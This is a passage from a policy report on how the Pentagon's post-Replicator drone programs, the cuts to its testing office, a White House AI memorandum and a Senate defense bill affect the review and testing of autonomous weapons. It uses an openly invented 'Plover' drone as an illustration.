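| Inspector general | How the Pentagon selected the first tranche | The second tranche, and whether any weapon was in the right category under the directive |
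| GAO | DIU's goals and the speed of its contracts | Replicator's deliveries, tests and weapons reviews |
| Journalists and the public | The rules, the named systems and some accidents | Totals, most test results, approvals, exemptions and waivers |

A check on the exemptions is still missing, and nobody is known to have asked GAO or the inspector general for one. Either office could do it despite the secrecy by assigning cleared staff to compare what each armed system's software can do with how the military service plans to use it and with the exemption record that the directive requires. The office could then publish a single sentence on whether the services had applied the rule correctly, without naming a weapon or giving a quantity.

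## How the successor programs treat review and testing

Those who thought fast fielding and careful review could coexist expected the review to last beyond Replicator, because clear rules help program managers too. Its successor programs kept testing, and one of them tests more before buying than Replicator seems to have. But their founding documents barely mention the directive, and they move many approvals closer to the people who want the weapons.

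### Who inherited Replicator

Hegseth signed a memo on 27 August 2025 creating Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead defenses against small drones. Nextgov's *Pentagon stands up new task force to coordinate anti-drone efforts* (2025) reported that the task force would take in Replicator 2. Replicator 1 went to DAWG later that year. On 29 June 2026, Hegseth put both organizations under a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems.

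By October DAWG had become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare, according to Colonel Michael Penn, whose drone unit began inside DAWG (Vincent 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*). Hegseth had announced a still larger body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. He also started two efforts that share Replicator's goal but did not grow out of it: a July 2025 order on small drones and a purchasing program called Drone Dominance.

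DAWG began with $225 million, less than a quarter of Replicator's $1 billion, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* puts the whole 2027 request for drones and counter-drone defenses at about $74 billion, including $20.6 billion for the defenses. Both 2027 figures are requests, and Replicator's leaders learned that a request does not guarantee an appropriation.

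| Program | Money and quantity | Who decides | Testing before large purchases | Is the directive named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator 1 | $1 billion; goal of at least 2,000 systems | The services, under the Deputy Secretary's steering group | Earlier test data and exercises | Officials cited it in public |
| July 2025 drone order | No total set | Colonels for units' own purchases, generals for large ones | Required, but not specified | No |
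| Task Force 401, including Replicator 2 | Up to $50 million per initiative | Its director, under the Deputy Secretary | Trials with Army units for some systems | Not among the founding memo's references |
| Drone Dominance | $1.1 billion; over 200,000 drones | Rank in a competition decides orders; a safety board reviews warheads | Trials flown by troops | Not in the rules for trials and orders |
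| Portfolio manager | Most smaller drone programs | The manager | Operational tests that the manager oversees | No, only "autonomy policy" |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not yet set | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not in the reported plan |

CSIS gives DAWG's budget but does not describe how it approved weapons. Since June 2026 the portfolio manager's rules have covered its programs.

### Approvals for small drones

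Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) on 10 July, seven weeks before Replicator's deadline. The order applies mainly to drones of up to about 55 pounds. Hegseth wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, and he wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance."

Colonels and officers of equal rank may now buy small drones, test them and train with them. They may also grant the cybersecurity approval that lets a unit operate a drone, if it stays off the Pentagon's networks. After testing, the first general or admiral in the chain of command may approve large purchases from American companies and add a drone to the "Blue List," the Pentagon's catalog of cleared models and parts. The order does not specify how many flights or what results the officer needs before approving.

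Other checks were shortened or dropped. Boards that review requests to arm small drones must respond within 30 days, though they may still refuse. Battery certification should take a week. With few exceptions, small drones no longer need the usual airworthiness approval or the formal release that confirms equipment is ready for troops. The Joint Chiefs' minimum training standards no longer cover small-drone operators, so each service sets its own.

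This is reasonable for a scout drone that weighs as much as a bag of groceries. Complying with rules written for aircraft that share the sky with airliners would cost more than the drone and protect few people. The order also restricts autonomy more than its tone suggests. Colonels may test autonomous small drones only if they are "non-lethal," and only in controlled environments. Hegseth rescinded two memos on buying drones but did not mention the directive, so its review and testing requirements still applied.

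The order's plan for software is harder to fit with those duties. Hegseth wanted units to log data every day for "nightly model retraining" and to load new software within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's quick approval. Suppose a battalion's fictional Plovers lose their targets under a new kind of jamming on Monday. Engineers retrain the tracking software overnight, and the battalion loads it on Tuesday. The cybersecurity check could catch malicious code, but it would not show whether the new software mistakenly switches from tracking tanks to tracking trucks. The directive still requires the Army to check that an update has not degraded critical safety features, but Hegseth's order provides no quick method for doing so.

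It also rates contracting officers and program executives by "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness." These measures are sensible given how slow purchasing had been, but they give officials no credit for finding faults.

### Drone Dominance and its trials

Drone Dominance is the closest match to Replicator in size. Its money comes from the July 2025 budget law, according to Flying's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’*. Hicks and Sherman credit the same law with the missing half of Replicator's funding. The program's website gives a goal of more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. At $1.1 billion, that allows about $5,500 per drone, compared with $500,000 per system if Replicator had bought 2,000.

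S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) sets fixed prices for the second phase. A drone that can strike up to 20 kilometers away costs $4,500, one for fighting in buildings and trenches costs $3,500, and a live or training payload for either costs $3,250. An armed long-range drone therefore costs $7,750, about a thirtieth of what the Army budgeted for a Switchblade 600 round and its share of the control equipment. The Switchblade is a larger weapon, so the two are not interchangeable. The price is also below the $10,000 to $50,000 that Kumar thought the Pentagon should aim for.

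Fewer drones will arrive ready to use as weapons than the total ordered. Companies must supply detonation equipment with at least 60 percent of their drones, and only three-quarters of those drones must come with live warheads. A planned second-phase order of 60,000 drones could include as few as 27,000 armed ones.

#### The first Gauntlet

Each of the four phases has a competitive trial called a Gauntlet, followed by orders for the winners. The first Gauntlet began on 17 February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. DefenseScoop reported that the original plan was to score a 10-kilometer strike across open ground and a one-kilometer strike in a mock town, each with a dummy payload of at least two kilograms.

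Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* describes roughly 800 flights over two weeks, across four kinds of missions. Travis Metz, who led the program, said the pace felt "insanely slow" to entrepreneurs and "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards. More than 100 military operators flew the drones after two hours of training on each system, according to Deltek's *Defense Wants To Dominate Drones But Faces A Thin Industrial Base*.

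Eleven of the 26 manufacturers in the Drone Dominance Gauntlet won. The published ranking combined flight performance, operators' ratings and production capacity, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The Pentagon then ordered 30,000 drones. It had planned to spend about $150 million on the phase, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Selects 25 Firms for Drone Dominance Program*. Replicator's missed deadline had shown that ordered drones may not arrive on time.

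Buying after a trial like this only partly answers Hartung's objection that Replicator announced its quantity before testing, because Drone Dominance also began with a published total. The trial was good for ranking drones and finding awkward controls, but it was too small to find rare faults. Each system flew about 30 times on average. Even if a system made no mistakes in 30 independent flights, testers could be 95 percent confident only that its mistake rate was below about one in ten.

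#### A harder second trial

Program officials changed the design after the first round. They promised companies faster feedback and operators more training, and accepted that different tasks need drones of different sizes, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reports. The second solicitation, published in April 2026, set out these steps:

| Step | What companies had to do | Who flew |
|---|---|---|
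| Qualifier, June | Prove safe flight, then fly at least 10 kilometers or enter a building through a window | Company pilots |
| Production test | Deliver 120 drones at least two weeks before the final | Nobody |
| Gauntlet II, planned for late August | Find and strike targets in scenarios not fully disclosed beforehand, under jamming | Troops, after about three days of training |
| Orders | Deliver 4,000 to 8,000 drones within five months | Nobody |

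A company must show that it can build the drone before it wins a large order, and troops must be able to use it without the company's help. This sequence is better than the one some of Replicator's systems appear to have followed. The trial is run by the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office responsible for test ranges, rather than by the unit or service that wants the drone. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, an officer at the center, explained the trial's design to companies in an open session, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. The Pentagon publishes the rankings but not the scoring method.

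The number of drones tested is still small for a weapon. Even if each of the 120 drones flew once without a mistaken strike, the same calculation would show only that the mistake rate was below about one in 40. A company that placed first could then receive an order for 8,000 drones.

Warheads go through a separate safety review. Before Gauntlet II, each lethal payload needed approval from a joint weapons-safety review "or an approved waiver." The review takes about 45 days, according to the Drone Dominance Program's rules for a separate warhead contest. The government offered to advise winners from the start and cover their review costs, which it estimated at about $500,000 per company. It planned to test ten live payloads of each type but did not guarantee approval.

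Paying for the review and starting it early is close to what Hicks and Kumar meant by responsible speed. But the review covers explosive safety, such as whether a warhead could go off too close to the operator, not whether the drone's software keeps tracking the right vehicle.

#### Extra credit for autonomy

Most small attack drones in the program would not need the senior review, because a pilot steers them to the target. In the second phase, officials nonetheless encourage companies to make their drones more autonomous. They list "effective automated target recognition" among the features that could set a drone apart, along with software that lets it continue its mission after the command link fails. They expect drones with advanced features to do better than ones that need constant piloting.

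Neither feature by itself makes a drone an autonomous weapon. But a company that combined them so that a jammed drone could find and choose a tank to attack on its own would have built the updated Plover. The Pentagon could test it at a Gauntlet, but would need senior approval before giving it to a unit for combat.

The S2MARTS rules for trials, scoring and delivery do not mention the directive. The application outline covers production, supply chains, payloads and radio links, but not whether the software could select targets. Somebody in the Pentagon may sort the entries on that basis later. Under Kumar's method, the question would have come up while companies were still designing their entries.

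The third phase will be more demanding, with unscripted scenarios and a test area where companies can adapt their drones to jamming within weeks. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* lists deep strike and close-quarters battle as its missions.

### Defenses against drones

In Task Force 401's founding memo, Hegseth expressed a similar dissatisfaction with delay, writing that the Pentagon must "focus on speed over process," according to Breaking Defense's *Task Force 401* (2025). The task force's director reports to the Deputy Secretary, can buy equipment directly and can approve up to $50 million per initiative. The memo's references, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Secretary of Defense* (2025), do not include the directive. The article adds that the Pentagon will review the task force after 36 months.

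The omission matters less here than it would for attack drones, since many defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. The first Replicator 2 purchase was also small, consisting of two DroneHunter F700 systems, according to the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Announces First Replicator 2 Purchase*.

Joint Interagency Task Force 401 claimed in *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026) that "speed and accountability can coexist." It reported over $30 million in rapid purchases and operational assessments alongside the Army's quick-reaction troops. By then it had renamed Replicator 2 "Domestic Shield." Air University's *Counter-UAS Marketplace Streamlines Acquisition* reports that the task force's online marketplace shows buyers test results before they order.

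The best evidence here concerns rules rather than equipment. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" left bases exposed to drones. In December 2025 Hegseth replaced about ten memos with one that gave commanders clear discretion to act, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. As Horowitz had argued about the directive, clarifying who may decide can speed up a decision without removing a check.

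In April 2026 the Department of War's inspector general announced an evaluation of how the services followed the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. Seven weeks later the office changed the objective and retitled the project *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026).

#### The counter-drone memo and its correction

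Hegseth went further in a memo dated 28 September 2026, which the Pentagon released on 2 October. It covers several approvals, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*:

- **Cybersecurity:** A single approval process is to take days or weeks instead of months, for systems that have already passed testing.
- **Radio frequencies:** The chief information officer had 30 days to recommend ways to speed up approval.
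- **Weapon safety:** Task Force 401 keeps a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures for reviewers to draw on.

None of these measures eliminates a review. Sharing hazard assessments is a particularly good way to save time, because five bases that want the same jammer can use one assessment instead of each doing their own.

The memo also changes reviewers' incentives. Vincent (2026) wrote in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Task Force 401. Recording delays is useful, since nobody could name a Replicator weapon that review had held up. But denials are sometimes right, and a safety officer who refuses a gun because its rounds could land in a nearby suburb would now have to log the refusal as a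 risk. Neither of Vincent's accounts mentions a matching record of mistaken approvals.

In the first version, a deputy general counsel for the portfolio manager's programs was to receive completed legal reviews and help coordinate "a fielding review." The corrected copy sends the legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through Task Force 401's legal adviser and drops the line about the fielding review. The only explanation is a footnote saying that the new version removes references to that deputy general counsel.

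The legal review is therefore still required, but it now goes through the organization that wants the equipment. It is less clear whether the fielding review still applies. Deleting a line about who coordinates a review doesn't cancel a review that another rule requires, and the line may never have referred to the senior review. But without it, officials have less guidance on who should arrange one.

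### One manager for buying and testing

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives one official more power over drones than anyone had under Replicator. Hicks's team had to persuade the services to buy, but the portfolio manager can direct their purchases and budgets for most small drones, uncrewed boats, ground vehicles, swarming software and counter-drone systems. The largest acquisition programs remain outside the portfolio.

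The manager decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees operational testing and sets safety certification standards. The manager must also brief the Deputy Secretary on test results each quarter, and can halt the fielding of any system "to the extent allowable by law." Replicator lacked this safeguard, as it had no comparable official who could stop a bad drone across every service.

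But the same manager is also responsible for delivering drones quickly. Hegseth wrote in his memo, "Speed of execution is paramount." The manager also decides which information about the portfolio is secret and leads its dealings with Congress. An official who approved a faulty drone for production would have a say over the test that exposed the fault, the classification of the results and what lawmakers heard about them. Other laws and offices limit these powers, but the memo gives one office several jobs that different people used to hold.

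It does not name the directive. The manager must coordinate with the under secretary for policy on changes to "autonomy policy." The under secretary keeps the lead on policy but must coordinate drone policy with the manager. This arrangement could bring in the kind of early policy advice Kumar described, or it could let the buyer help loosen the rule.

A new executive board advises the manager. Its listed members include three of the four officials who take part in senior reviews, but not the under secretary for policy. The Deputy Secretary chairs the board, can add members, and can also waive the senior review. This overlap of roles existed under Hicks and now continues on a much larger scale.

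### The Autonomous Warfare Command

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the new command to "fuse procurement with operations." A four-star officer would lead it with "service-like authorities," and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for its creation. Under Replicator, Indo-Pacific Command explained what it needed and the services bought it. If one command both buys drones and prepares troops to fight with them, operators' complaints should reach engineers faster. The command would also be less independent when judging whether the drones it bought worked.

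The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed something similar in June 2026. Its version of the annual defense bill would let the Pentagon create a robotics command with special testing powers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The Air & Space Forces Association objected that this would greatly complicate how the services develop and use drones.

None of the milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) concerns testing or weapons review. The article describes a one-page plan that the leaders of Project Agincourt, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued on 30 November. Guidance was due to go to the forces by 4 December. The team is to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of the month, and the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command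 should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

West and Strasiser added that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." "Available" means that Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has. Vincent notes that a new unified combatant command needs authorization in law. But the senior review and its waiver rest on a department directive, so Hegseth could probably give the new commander a role in either without waiting for Congress. The Pentagon would still have to notify Congress of any waiver.

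## How the rule and the testing office changed after 2025

Most of the founding documents for Replicator's successors do not mention the directive, and none repeals it. Cutting the staff who check compliance or rewriting the text can weaken such a rule without breaking it. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) by about half in May 2025, and President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026. Five days later, a Senate committee approved a bill that would write much of the existing rule into law.

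### The cuts to DOT&E

Hegseth's memo of late May 2025 left DOT&E with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, some of it not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons. Greenwalt had made a similar complaint to Congress in 2023.

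Dropping work that no law requires would affect cheap drones most, because DOT&E may choose whether to oversee small programs. The office would still examine fighter upgrades and missile-defense sensors, but it would have few people left to examine a $4,500 drone, even when the Pentagon orders tens of thousands of them.

The cut came too late to explain how Replicator tested its systems, since the Pentagon had announced both tranches at least six months earlier. It matters more for the larger programs that followed.

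The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its request for fiscal 2027, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress decides whether to make the cut. A draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) shows that committee staff were still preparing for the committee's vote on 15 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

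Some of the directive's safeguards depend on DOT&E much more than others:

| Safeguard | Who carries it out | Does it depend on DOT&E? |
|---|---|---|
| First operational test | The service buying the weapon | Only for programs on DOT&E's oversight list |
| Retesting after a change | The service | Yes, because DOT&E directs how much retesting takes place |
| Legal review | Lawyers | No |
| Senior review before fielding | Three top officials | Indirectly, because they need reliable test results |
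| Urgent-need waiver | The Deputy Secretary | No |

Retesting is probably most at risk, because software changes so often. If the services fielded 20 models of armed drone and each got a significant software update every month, DOT&E would have to decide 240 times a year, or about once every working day, how much retesting an update needs. An office of 46 people that also oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons could do this only by writing general rules or by leaving most decisions to the services. General rules might work well for routine updates, but they would be less reliable for one like the invented Plover's, which looks minor yet lets the drone choose its own target.

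The services still have their own testers despite the cuts to DOT&E. But since June 2026, the portfolio manager who buys most small drones has also overseen their operational tests. The Pentagon has given the buyer more control over these tests while shrinking the office that could check them independently.

### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump signed the White House memorandum, known as NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, and only one sentence concerns the directive. That sentence required Hegseth to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have the directive reviewed every year.

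As of 6 December 2026, the Pentagon had not published an update to the rule, and there were no public reports that it had issued one, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Hegseth could have signed a new version without releasing it, though the Pentagon published both the 2012 and 2023 versions. Congress's defense committees should know whether he did, since a 2023 law entitles them to a briefing within 30 days of any change.

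Without a new text of the rule, nobody outside the Pentagon can compare the old definitions, reviews, exemptions and waiver with the new ones. The memorandum gives no instructions on any of these. It requires only that the update respect the chain of command and fit the administration's general AI policy, which includes promises of both speed and assurance.

The policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," and the memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy." It also requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be rigorously tested and "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and it makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Officials could cite the call for rapid deployment to argue that the senior review is unnecessary, or the testing and reliability requirements to argue for keeping it.

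The memorandum defines its four assurance terms:

| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | What it might require of a Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It hits the marked tank in the weather its designers planned for |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended ones | It still recognizes the tank in snow, although engineers trained it on summer pictures |
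| Steerable | People can shape its internal behavior toward set objectives | Engineers can make it ignore ambulances |
| Controllable | People can monitor what it does and correct it as needed | An operator can watch the dive and call it off |

If applied literally, the last requirement would be stricter than the 2023 directive. Under the directive, senior officials can approve a Plover that searches for tanks after jamming cuts its link. But nobody can monitor or correct a jammed Plover in flight, so it would not meet the memorandum's definition of controllable.

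Pentagon lawyers could reply that the definition covers the whole system over time, and that engineers can correct the Plovers between missions by retraining them. This looser reading would require little more than good maintenance, but the strict one would rule out the weapons that Hammes thinks the United States has a moral duty to field. The memorandum doesn't use the directive's phrase about human judgment over the use of force, so it gives little help in choosing between the two readings.

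It also sets no numerical standards for the four qualities. It ordered Hegseth, the director of the National Security Agency and the head of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October. It also called for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it. Both could help with the shortage of suitable facilities that testers had complained about in 2025. They would add shared methods and equipment, but not the independent judgment that DOT&E is supposed to provide.

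### What people expected from the update

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told its clients that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. That is a fair description of the memorandum's emphasis, but both assessments came within a week of its signing, too early to know what the Pentagon would write.

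The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was harsher. It wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC's criticism concerns surveillance and civil liberties more than weapons, and the old guardrails on weapons were still in place six months later.

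Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, did worry about weapons, and he wrote to Hegseth to ask what was going into the update. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He feared that the Pentagon would move too fast to think about the consequences. He also argued that taking people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, which makes it easier to go to war. Better testing would not answer the second objection, which would apply even to a drone that never hit the wrong vehicle.

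A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the directive "maintains" that an operator has always been in the loop. This is wrong, because the directive has no such requirement. The mistake is common, but it matters more when the department making it is also rewriting the directive. If officials believe that the directive requires a person to approve every attack, they may write a stricter update than they realize. If they only find the phrase "in the loop" reassuring, the public may think it has a protection that it lacks.

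Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and said his team had written the current text so that it could adapt to new technology. This repeats the coexistence argument, which still largely leaves out the risk to bystanders. Horowitz did think it would be useful for Congress to pass a law making people central to decisions about force.

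Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any policy on this technology could be out of date six months after officials wrote it. This is the best argument for the yearly review, since more than ten years passed between the first two versions of the directive. But program managers value stable rules. A company that spends two years designing a drone to meet one version might have to satisfy two more before troops receive it.

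#### A proposal to refine the definitions

Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon should tighten the directive's definitions and leave its structure alone. Its two main proposals were to explain how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" and to plan for AI that works outside the weapon itself.

The first proposal would help with the scattering tanks. If a swarm pursues members of a formation that has broken up, and the attack violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The Pentagon could limit how long an operator's choice of a formation remains valid. A tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within about 20 square kilometers after five minutes, a sixteenth of the area it could reach in 20 minutes. With a five-minute limit, the swarm would have far less ground in which to mistake another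 vehicle for one of the chosen tanks.

No single limit would suit every setting, since five minutes might be too long in a town full of vehicles and needlessly short for a warship on an empty sea. The Pentagon could instead require each service to set a limit for each weapon and write down its reasons. An inspector could then compare the software with that limit.

The second proposal concerns what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare," in which AI systems plan and test courses of action and offer them to commanders. The directive's definitions concern weapons, so it is unclear how they apply to such software. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If people selected every target, the munitions were not autonomous under the directive. But an officer approving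 strikes at that rate would have little time to question a recommendation.

Just Security also warns that defense contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Clearer definitions would make those descriptions easier to check.

#### Company limits and compliance

Some AI companies limit how the military may use their models. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon adopted a policy in 2026 requiring its suppliers to accept "any lawful use." Anthropic refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

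This dispute makes the wording of the directive more important. The senior review is department policy, so the Pentagon could drop it and still call an autonomous weapon a lawful use. A supplier that had accepted the new terms could not object under its contract. The argument that elected governments, not companies, should set the limits on weapons is reasonable, but it is strongest when the government's own limits are hard to remove.

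NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the congressional watchdog on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials said these projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the directive, although the directive requires weapons with AI to follow the Pentagon's AI principles. The finding therefore doesn't prove that anyone broke the weapons rule, but it weakens the claim that a written policy is enough on its own.

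### The Senate committee's text

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026. Its provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions into its basic draft, so they had support from both parties.

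Arms Control Today reports that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons in its text and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the text would also turn the directive's existing review process into law, keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

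NOTUS reported that the bill's text does not spell out what human judgment would look like. Arms Control Today described the committee as trying to elaborate on the idea by listing features that a system must have. Both descriptions are accurate, because the list specifies what engineers must build but not how long an officer should study a target or what the officer should know about it before approving an attack.

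The listed features would be hard to provide on a cheap drone under jamming:

| Required feature | What it would mean for a Plover that searches after losing its link |
|---|---|
| Human supervision, with a way to intervene or end the attack | No operator can reach it, though a timer that ends the search might count |
| A fail-safe that allows manual control | It would have to fly out of the jamming before an operator could take over |
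| Monitoring data for its controllers | They would receive none until the link returned |
| Records of target data and the logic of each choice | The explosion would destroy them unless the drone had already sent them |

A strict reading would therefore prohibit some weapons that senior officials can approve today. The committee probably did not intend that, given its enthusiasm for autonomy. The Pentagon might argue that a system "allows for" supervision if an operator can supervise it whenever communications work. Congress could avoid the argument by stating whether the features must work during jamming.

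The record-keeping requirement may be the most useful item on the list. If a Plover destroyed a civilian truck, investigators would want to know what its camera recorded and why the software classified the truck as a tank. A drone could send a single picture and a few numbers just before its dive. Heavy jamming might block even that, so a practical rule might require the drone to attempt the transmission and the Army to keep whatever arrived.

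#### Testing criteria and a record of failures

The bill would set criteria for testing covered systems and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that they work as expected against enemies who adapt. This would cover the small purchases that could escape the office's oversight under Replicator. But DOT&E would take on this extra work while the Pentagon was shrinking the office. Unless Congress provides more money, DOT&E would probably have to rely on the services' own test reports for most small weapons.

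The committee also wants a central repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. NOTUS adds that the Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

Pooling reports would help testers find rare faults. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 200 flights on average, a unit that flies it 50 times will probably not see the fault. If ten such units report to the same place, there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one will record it. Testers who see two similar reports from different units can then look for a common cause.

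The repository could be used to estimate how common a fault is only if it also included the number of flights without problems. Anduril's figures for its Altius drones, by contrast, included total flying hours but not the number of failures.

Honest reporting will depend on incentives, and Hegseth's recent drone orders reward speed. That gives program managers a reason to call a drone's wrong turn a training error. Near misses are especially easy to leave out because they cause no injuries or wrecks that need explaining.

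The bill would also prohibit the military from using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. The planning provision could apply to software that the directive's definitions don't clearly cover.

### What a law would change

Hicks approved the 2023 directive as Deputy Secretary, and a later deputy can replace it the same way, without a vote in Congress. If a statute required the review, the Pentagon would need an act of Congress to abolish it.

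Congress's existing reporting laws do not provide the same protection, because they rely largely on the directive's categories. If a revised directive exempted more weapons, officials would need fewer waivers and have less to report, even if troops received more autonomous weapons. A law could prevent this by defining which weapons need the review.

The effect of a statute would therefore depend largely on its details. If Congress included broad exemptions and an open-ended waiver, it would make those permanent too. Human Rights Watch would still object that the law allowed autonomous weapons to target people. A strict law might block a useful defensive weapon that nobody had imagined when Congress wrote the definitions.

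Rounds's concern about outdated rules applies more strongly to a statute than to a directive. But Congress passes a defense bill every year and could use it to correct mistakes. It could also put only the main duties into law, such as the review, the tests and the record of incidents, and let the Pentagon write the technical standards.

DOT&E's history shows the limits of a law. Congress created the office by statute in 1983 to judge weapons independently. Hegseth could not abolish it, but he could still remove half its staff. Similarly, a future secretary could obey a law requiring three officials to review each weapon but give them too few people to examine the evidence properly.

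### Where the bill stands

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains that the annual defense act sets policy and authorizes spending. Congress provides the money in separate appropriations bills, so the Senate committee's text could become law without restoring DOT&E's budget.

The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Senators made a new motion on 27 July. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

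Draft text from a House Armed Services subcommittee addressed the shortage of places to test weapons. It would have the Pentagon keep a central list of public, academic and private facilities that can test them, and would let the Test Resource Management Center set up regional hubs. This could shorten the wait for a test range without lowering the standard for passing, but it would not by itself determine who judges the results.

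House and Senate leaders were still assembling a final bill in December. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that they might release it within days, with new limits on chip exports attached. The negotiators could keep, soften or drop the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons.
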